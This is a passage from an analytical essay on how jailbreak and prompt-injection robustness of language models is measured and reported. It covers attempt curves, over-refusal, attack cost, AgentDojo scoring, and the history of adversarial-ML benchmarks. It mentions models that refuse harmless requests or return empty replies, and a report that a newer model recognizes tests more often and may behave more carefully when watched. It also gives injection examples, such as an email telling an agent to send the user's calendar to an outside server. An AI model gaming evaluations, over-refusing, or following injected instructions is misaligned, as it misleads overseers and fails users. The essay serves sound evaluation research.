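These problems leave a conclusion unsupported but don't show that it is false. Later researchers often can't find out which conclusions were right, because papers tend to describe their success rates ambiguously and the code to calculate them is often missing. Unless a team saved detailed records of its attempts, the only way to check is to run the experiment again, as Chouldechova and colleagues had to do.

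### What a single failure proves

Much red teaming aims to find harmful behaviour that developers didn't know about and involves no comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this work from most of their criticism. If a model gives working instructions for a crime, that proves it can do so, whatever the success rate on other requests. A person still has to confirm that the reply is harmful, and ideally get the model to produce it again. The example doesn't show how often the model fails or how it compares with others, but a developer can start fixing the problem without knowing either.

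A test with no failures can't prove that a model never fails, since it can easily miss a rare failure. But Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result can still be good evidence that failures are uncommon, depending on the failure rate the test is meant to rule out. Suppose a test has 520 independent requests, as many as AdvBench. A model that fails on 1% of such requests has only about a 0.5% chance of passing them all, but a model that fails on 0.1% has a 59% chance.

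## What do testers now report besides a single success rate?

AI companies publish many of their test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. By autumn 2026, companies and outside testers were reporting the plain success rate along with how success grows with repeated attempts, how often a model refuses harmless requests, how much a harmful answer would help someone, and how much work an attack takes.

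### Success over many attempts

An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt may still succeed if the attacker can try hundreds of times. Some developers therefore publish attempt curves, which show the success rate after different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 did this for prompt injections, with separate results for different settings and safeguards. The table compares Opus 4.6 with three other models. The Claude Mythos Preview figures come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for that model, and the last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

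| Model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART, a prompt injection benchmark | 0.6% | 4.8% after 100 |
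| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks collected by the testing company Gray Swan | – | 27.0% after 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same attacks, with safeguards | – | 8.5% after 15 |

How quickly the success rate rises with repeated attempts is also informative. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 in the second row had the same 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 86% of the time. The actual rate was below 86% even after 200 attempts, so some test scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others.

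OpenAI uses a similar measure for jailbreaks. Its automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. They get $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model with a few weak spots can therefore score poorly even if it does well on average.

OpenAI reports the results of its own prompt injection tests as an average per attempt. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold, to 0.21%. But an attacker can plant instructions in many web pages or emails. If 1,000 attempts each had an independent 0.21% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 88%.

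Attempt curves leave out the chance of getting caught, which is higher for someone who sends 200 suspicious requests from one account than for someone who plants instructions in web pages. The Gray Swan results are also weak evidence about attacks designed for Astra, because contestants submitted their attacks by April 2026, months before Astra was released.

### Refusals and useful answers

JailbreakBench includes harmless requests to catch models that look safe only because they refuse too much, and developers also run this kind of test. OpenAI plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and found that Astra improved on both. In tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

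A test that rewards models for answering borderline requests can miss other ways of giving users worse service. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 has filters that can pass a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Someone with an innocent biology question may then get a worse answer, which a count of refusals would not include.

The security company Reco found an even larger difference in how these two models behave. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores in its tests, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 typically pointed out the injected instruction and explained why it wouldn't follow it. Both responses stop the attack, but an empty one doesn't tell the user what went wrong.

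Other measures score how useful a harmful answer would be, as StrongREJECT does. OpenAI's conversation tests give a model a worse score if its replies could meaningfully help with a harmful request. A model can therefore do well without refusing outright, for example by answering only the harmless part of a question. But a model can also do well because it lacks the knowledge to help, so its successor may do worse just because it has more knowledge.

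### What an attack costs

Two attacks that each produce one final reply can require very different amounts of work. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the gradient attack went through 250 rounds of 512 candidate texts, up to 128,000 in total, before the model wrote the reply that counted, while the science-fiction scenario used a ready-made template. Reporting the computation, the number of calls to the model and the hours of human work would show the difference. It would also let testers credit defenses that make attacks require more work without stopping them completely.

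The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives what is probably the same comparison, from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. AISI's red team, which Xander Davies leads, had broken every system it tested, so a success rate would have stayed at 100% and shown no progress.

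The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the lab's team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

A few hours of searching can be a noisy measure, because luck affects when someone finds a jailbreak. Suppose the testers search each of two equally secure models once, and are equally likely to succeed at any moment. The chance that the second search takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is

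$$\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

A 40-fold increase would happen by luck only about 2.4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a search would take at least twice as long by luck a third of the time, so confirming a small improvement would require repeated searches.

The result also depends on who is testing. Testers learn from each model they break, which can make the next one seem weaker than it is. New tools have a similar effect, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated way to find universal jailbreaks. Finding one for the first time may take seven hours, but anyone who gets a copy can use it immediately.

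The gains were also uneven. Davies reports that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break, and scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards, so a long search time in biology may be a poor guide to search times on topics where developers have done less of that work.

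### Scoring the task and the attack together

Prompt injection tests usually give an agent a task from its user, so evaluators can measure whether it completes the task and whether it obeys the attacker. *AgentDojo* (2024) is designed to score both. It simulates office work, banking, travel booking and team chat, and pairs ordinary user tasks with injected ones. For example, a user might ask for a summary of unread emails, one of which tells the agent to send the user's calendar to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 such pairs.

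After each run, software checks what has changed in the simulation, such as whether the agent sent an email or moved money. This avoids the errors of a judge that reads replies, but the software can detect only the outcomes that someone has written a check for. *AgentDojo* reports three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
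- Targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which it does what the attacker wanted.

An agent that never acts has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. An agent that obeys every instruction it reads may complete nearly all its tasks when there is no attack, but it will also carry out most of the attacker's instructions. A weak agent can also look safe because it tries to obey the attacker and fails. *AgentDojo* therefore also gives agents the injected tasks as ordinary requests, to see whether they can do them.

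*AutoDojo* (2026) shows how misleading one of these numbers can be. It tested PIGuard, a filter against prompt injections, on an agent that used the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced a fixed attack's success rate from less than 10% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. AutoDojo's own attacks, which adapt to their target, still succeeded 8.2% of the time against the filtered agent, more often than the fixed attack had succeeded without the filter.

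The success rate also depends on how much the user leaves the agent to decide. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, but only 13.9% when the user fully specified the task. A benchmark with mostly fully specified tasks would make the same agent look much safer.

Some users of *AgentDojo* still emphasize one number. xAI used the benchmark to test whether attackers could take control of Grok 4, and the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names the attack success rate as the primary measure.

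### Can these numbers be compared across companies?

The figures that companies publish about their own models mostly can't be compared. In the table of attempt curves, GPT-6 Astra has an attack success rate of 8.5% after 15 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview has 4.8% after 100. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview is safer, because the attacks were different and may not have been equally strong. Safeguards were also on in some tests and off in others. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that Anthropic's card compared 14 models on the same benchmark, ART. Google's Gemini models had success rates of up to 75.6% after 100 attempts, but those figures come from Anthropic, a competitor.

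Even comparisons within one company can be unfair to older models. For its fixed jailbreak test, OpenAI used prompts that attacking models had written to get past earlier GPT models, so, as it acknowledges, those models are expected to score lower. If a team kept only the prompts that fooled its old model, that model would score zero, and a new one with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would look far better. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and data change. Long-term progress is also harder to follow because OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests on which recent models' scores had become too high to be informative.

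Outside testers can run the same test on many companies' models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, and covers 54 models. These are some of its results from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
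| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These differences are easier to interpret than those between system cards. But the headline figure covers only one attempt, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which also makes them harder for others to check.

Success in the company's public contests depends heavily on the attacker. In one that ended in late November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Only 1,179 participants had any success, and they averaged about 133 breaks each, so the overall rate doesn't describe a typical participant or a skilled one.

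A test of a complete product can also hide changes in its parts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared how versions of the model with different safeguards responded to requests for help evading biological screening. Every version with full safeguards refused them. But when SecureBio tested an early version without the separate biological filters, the model itself rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. That result doesn't show how far the fix extends to other requests.

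Testers also turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured hacking ability this way and warned that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on.

All these measures rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. That may be getting less true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that behaves more carefully when it recognizes a test could score better on every measure without becoming safer for users.

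### Did defenses change too?

Some recent defenses aim to make models resist injected instructions while still completing legitimate tasks, the two abilities that *AgentDojo* scores. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, which the company built partly because the common robustness tests had become too easy for its latest models. OpenAI uses these attacks in adversarial training that has both goals.

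Training against an automated attacker can produce a model that resists mainly that attacker, as happened with image classifiers. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI said that its prompt injection tests came from the same data as its training examples and so didn't measure resistance to new attacks. For Astra's fixed jailbreak test, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Google DeepMind (2025) had made a related change for Gemini. It included adaptive attacks in its evaluations because simple defenses had worked well against basic attacks.

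Developers have also worked on filters that make fewer mistakes. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports fewer false alarms than when Fable 5 launched. OpenAI said its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. Because these safeguards could also get in the way of harmless users, OpenAI let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Over-refusal tests may have encouraged this work, but companies had a commercial reason to do it anyway, since customers who can't get an answer may leave.

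Another approach, used in Progent, is to limit what an agent can do even if an injected instruction misleads it. Joint scoring suits such designs because it exposes rules that are too strict. A rule against all payments would stop every theft, but it would also stop the agent from paying the user's bills. Tasks in which the user leaves the choice of action open may be the hardest, since the rules then have to permit more. *AutoDojo*'s attacks also worked best on these tasks.

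People who build attacks still use the plain success rate as a selling point. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark for business agents, advertises the leading success rates against models from every major provider and describes itself as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A high rate helps show that a test isn't too easy, but it also gives benchmark designers a reason to favor scenarios in which agents fail.

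Developers still make trade-offs that a single success rate does not show. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had declined in its GPT-6.2 models and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. If the adjustment made the models refuse more, it could lower the attack success rate without making the remaining answers any harder to extract. The models would also refuse more legitimate questions about biology or security, and OpenAI could measure that increase by sending the same harmless requests before and after the change.

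## Did narrow metrics hold the field back or make progress possible?

Companies now publish far more numbers about attacks on language models than image researchers had about attacks on classifiers, but Rando and colleagues think it has become harder to tell whether defenses are improving. Their 2025 position paper calls resistance to small pixel changes a "toy" problem that researchers still haven't solved. But the people working on it agreed on what the attacker could do and what counted as a mistake, so they could see how little progress they were making.

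### What a toy problem offers

Machine unlearning originally aimed to make a model forget one training example so completely that nobody could distinguish it from a model that had never seen the example. Researchers could define success exactly, and they found methods that achieve it. Language model developers now want to remove whole topics, such as knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the model useful to virologists. That knowledge may come from countless texts, so researchers can't list the examples to remove, and training a second model without them for comparison would cost too much.

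Attackers have become more powerful too. Some developers try to build models that stay safe even if an attacker trains them further. This attacker would make no sense in the pixel test, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can teach it wrong answers. But an attacker would retrain a language model to extract dangerous knowledge, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. Evaluators then have to search through possible changes to the weights, and a model often has 1,000 times as many weights as an input has values.

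Outsiders can't always tell which model they tested, because companies update their models without announcing it. If an attack works in March and fails in June, the company may have improved the model's training or just blocked that one attack.

Rando and colleagues want each paper to state whether it serves security or science, so that readers can judge it by the right standard. A security paper can be valuable without a precise definition of harm if it shows, for example, how to manipulate a popular chatbot. For science, they recommend formal sub-problems with clear rules, like those of the pixel test. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar case. It criticizes the pursuit of record attack success rates on companies' private models, where other researchers can't reproduce the results, and recommends community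 leaderboards.

A formal sub-problem for jailbreaks could limit the attacker to a prefix of fixed length. The half of AdvBench that asks for exact harmful passages has a clear rule for success, but later papers mostly used the half that needs a judge. Researchers don't always have to give up realism for a precise score. In AgentDojo, software checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending money, while the attacker may write any text. Rando and colleagues praise the precision of such tests, but note that the tests rely on simulations and that adding new tasks takes a lot of work.

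### Did simple tests divert effort?

The opposite view is that researchers left the pixel test because they were finally ready to work on the real problem, an attacker who can submit anything. Rando and colleagues discuss this objection. It has some merit, since Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing real-world example of an attacker who had to keep changes imperceptible.

Carlini, who is also on Rando's team, had made a similar complaint in a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, which compared research on robustness with research on image generation. By 2022, a program could draw a corgi riding a bicycle through Times Square, but there had been no comparable change in robustness. The slides included the question "Who even is the adversary here?" and a call for more attacks and defenses on practical systems. That call is compatible with the later advice to study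 formal problems, as long as each paper is clear about its aim.

Researchers certainly put a lot of work into the pixel test. According to a notice for a 2019 talk by Carlini, there were over 1,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, with more than one new paper a day. But nobody knows what those researchers would have studied instead. Szegedy and colleagues were curious about neural networks, and without this toy security problem, people with similar interests might never have worked on spam, malware or any other security problem.

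Rando and colleagues also argue that if researchers can't make progress on carefully limited problems, they have little hope of solving broader ones. This holds if the broader problem includes the limited one and gives the defender no extra help, but jailbreaks may not meet either condition. An image classifier has to recognize guacamole without ever calling a cat guacamole, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the input. Companies can also add filters and other protections that the pixel test doesn't allow.

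Rando and colleagues reply that attackers can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, which makes "never" hard to define. They accept that layers of protection help users, but object that outsiders can't test such systems rigorously. These are good reasons to doubt claims of perfect safety, but a decade of poor results in defending against pixel changes is fairly weak evidence that layered defenses will fail.

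*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) criticizes both leaderboard gains and formal guarantees in idealized settings as ways to judge research. It argues that researchers should design experiments around the idea they want to test. Such experiments would help explain why a defense works, but they would make competing ideas harder to compare.

### Are newer models harder to attack?

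Another objection is that the field is already making progress, because newer models resist attacks better than older ones. Rando and colleagues allow that this may be true in general, but they distinguish the average case from the worst case. Even if a much smaller share of jailbreak attempts works, an attacker who can make thousands may still succeed.

Their evidence about newer models ends in early 2025. Since then, AISI has reported that its experts needed far longer to find a universal jailbreak for a newer model than for one from six months earlier, although they still broke every system they tested. This is evidence about the worst case, because the experts could adapt their attacks. The claim in the title of Rando's paper that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress" is therefore too strong if making attacks take longer counts as progress, but easier to defend if only a model that nobody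 can break would count.

AISI also measured this improvement without a formal limit on the attacker. Its result suggests that researchers can track some kinds of progress on poorly defined problems, but they need skilled testers and access to the models. A university group can download a CIFAR-10 model and run AutoAttack, but it can't easily repeat AISI's measurement.

### How benchmarks narrowed machine learning

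Koch and Peterson studied how benchmarks changed AI research as a whole. They interviewed 45 people and analyzed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018, searching for keywords related to five approaches to AI. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the number of papers on other methods stayed flat, so their share of the growing field shrank.

But benchmarks had been around for 25 years by then. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its first competition in 1987, between two speech recognition programs. A statistical program narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules, and won decisively the next year. Accuracy on shared tests soon became the main measure of success, yet several kinds of methods continued to thrive. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were all popular at times.

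The field narrowed only when graphics chips and large collections of labeled images let neural networks far outperform other methods. The winning network in the 2012 ImageNet competition had nearly the same design as one from 1989, but was much larger. Koch and Peterson therefore blame a combination of benchmarks, computing power, data and industry money. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where deep learning excelled, while the networks' opacity made other kinds of evaluation harder.

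Defenses for image classifiers narrowed in a similar way, as adversarial training won out over many rivals. But most of those rivals failed when outsiders attacked them, so the field narrowed partly because researchers learned which methods work. Counting papers isn't enough to tell whether a field has ruled out bad ideas or neglected good ones.

Researchers also concentrated on fewer datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined 26,691 papers on 133 machine learning tasks. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Between 2015 and 2020, the coefficient rose by 0.113 after adjusting for the size and age of each task, though the increase was smaller for language tasks. The median task reached 0.60 in 2020. A task with four datasets would have that value if one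 dataset accounted for 70 of 100 uses and the others for ten each.

Such concentration may delay progress. Lotfi and colleagues recall that support vector machines outperformed neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, so researchers turned away from the method that later transformed the field. Translation programs based on neural networks existed by 1997, but statistical ones outperformed them for many years. The benchmarks did eventually show that neural translation was better, once researchers had enough data and computing power to make it work. An approach that needs resources nobody has yet will score poorly on current benchmarks, and researchers may abandon it before those resources become available.

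### What shared tests made possible

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes AI's rapid progress to shared data, shared code and open competitions with a common score. These let a researcher rerun someone else's experiment within minutes, change one part and see whether the result improves. Donoho thinks these practices mattered more than deep learning. He argues that other methods would also have improved with the same investment, and that a different design could have matched the 2012 ImageNet winner. If he is right, shared tests reliably produce improvement, but an early win can determine which method researchers improve.

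Shared benchmarks can also help unpopular ideas gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that many researchers looked down on deep learning until it achieved striking results on a benchmark they understood. He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, they might have taken many more years to accept it. In the same collection, Kyunghyun Cho sees nothing special about academic benchmarks and thinks researchers could evaluate models much better if they weren't trying to publish as many papers as possible.

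In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt suggests that benchmarks worked despite their flaws because the ranking of models stays much the same from one dataset to another, even though their scores often change. To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but differs from it as much as possible in other ways. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

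Rankings of defenses have been much less stable. They changed when AutoAttack replaced the original papers' attacks, and when Laidlaw and colleagues tested models under several kinds of attack. Ordinary test photographs are the same for every model, but a robustness score also depends on how well someone attacks each model. Researchers in adversarial machine learning therefore needed a shared attack as well as shared data, and even a shared attack could miss weaknesses in an unusual defense.

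The shared measures did help researchers recognize some progress. In the 2022 talk, Carlini said the field had become very good at evaluating defenses, at least when people tried hard. The result that surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet. He previewed work in which a diffusion model, a type of model developed to generate images rather than defend classifiers, competed with six years of effort to train robust networks. This supports the argument by Lotfi and colleagues that useful ideas often come from elsewhere, but a standard measure also made it easy to see how well this one worked.

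Hardt expects benchmarks to be less reliable for language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, so one model may have seen more material resembling the test than another. Many benchmarks also combine scores from different tasks, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the top models. ImageNet's success is therefore limited evidence that a jailbreak leaderboard would work equally well.

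### Data, computing power, reviewers and money

Researchers had practical reasons to use small images, whatever the metric. MNIST and CIFAR-10 were already popular when work on adversarial examples took off. Koch and colleagues found that in most machine learning tasks, the majority of papers used datasets created for other tasks. Adversarial training with seven attack steps also requires about eight gradient computations per training step instead of one, which is much more practical on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

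Generating attacks takes even more computation for language models. According to Beyer and colleagues, the attack from Zou and colleagues runs a model 256,000 times for each prompt at its default settings. Generating new attacks throughout training, as image researchers do, would take an extremely large amount of computation. That alone could explain why researchers train many defenses mainly on known attacks, even if they would prefer something stronger.

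The influence of reviewers is harder to separate from that of metrics, because reviewers help decide which metrics matter. Koch and Peterson write that a record score became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine learning venues. *The Benchmark Lottery* describes peer review and investment as ways researchers collectively choose which shared tasks are important. The same robustness score would have had less influence if reviewers had been more willing to accept papers without record scores.

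But reviewers also have preferences that have little to do with scores. In the 2021 talk *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini quotes a reviewer who criticized a paper for breaking defenses with existing techniques, "hence the technical part is not novel". Users of a new defense need to know if an old attack can break it. A preference for novelty makes careful re-testing less attractive, even if everyone uses a good metric. Beyer and colleagues therefore want reviewers to reject papers with poor evaluations, and conference organizers to write testing guidelines for each subfield.

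Funding has changed too. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Lotfi and colleagues cite evidence that research involving private companies covers a narrower range of topics but has more influence than academic work. These findings are about AI in general, not adversarial machine learning. Few of the security papers reviewed by Apruzzese and colleagues dealt with spam or phishing, though one might expect many to if companies' practical worries had set the agenda. Companies may do such work in private, but funding alone doesn't explain why the public research focused so heavily on images.

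### What chatbots changed

The arrival of chatbots best explains why researchers moved to language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Zou and colleagues published AdvBench in 2023, and HarmBench and JailbreakBench followed in 2024. The topic had therefore attracted researchers before they had a shared test for it. Researchers still calculated robust accuracy the same way, so a change in that metric can't have caused the move.

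The number of new entries in the CIFAR-10 ranking fell sharply in 2023, which fits this timing, but partly recovered in 2024. For researchers who saw diminishing returns on that benchmark, chatbots were a new subject with millions of users and failures anyone could understand.

Metrics influenced how researchers studied a topic more than which topic they chose. Convenience can explain why so many defense papers used CIFAR-10. Their choice to train and test at a perturbation budget of 8/255 is much better explained by a shared convention, since other budgets would have been just as easy to use. Similarly, chatbots explain the interest in jailbreaks, but not why translation attacks ranked first when Nguyen and colleagues counted refusal phrases.

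The new measure for membership inference also changed which attacks looked best, though researchers kept using many of the same images. A new metric can give researchers a reason to prefer a different method on data they already have, but to study spam filters or private company systems, they also need someone to give them access.
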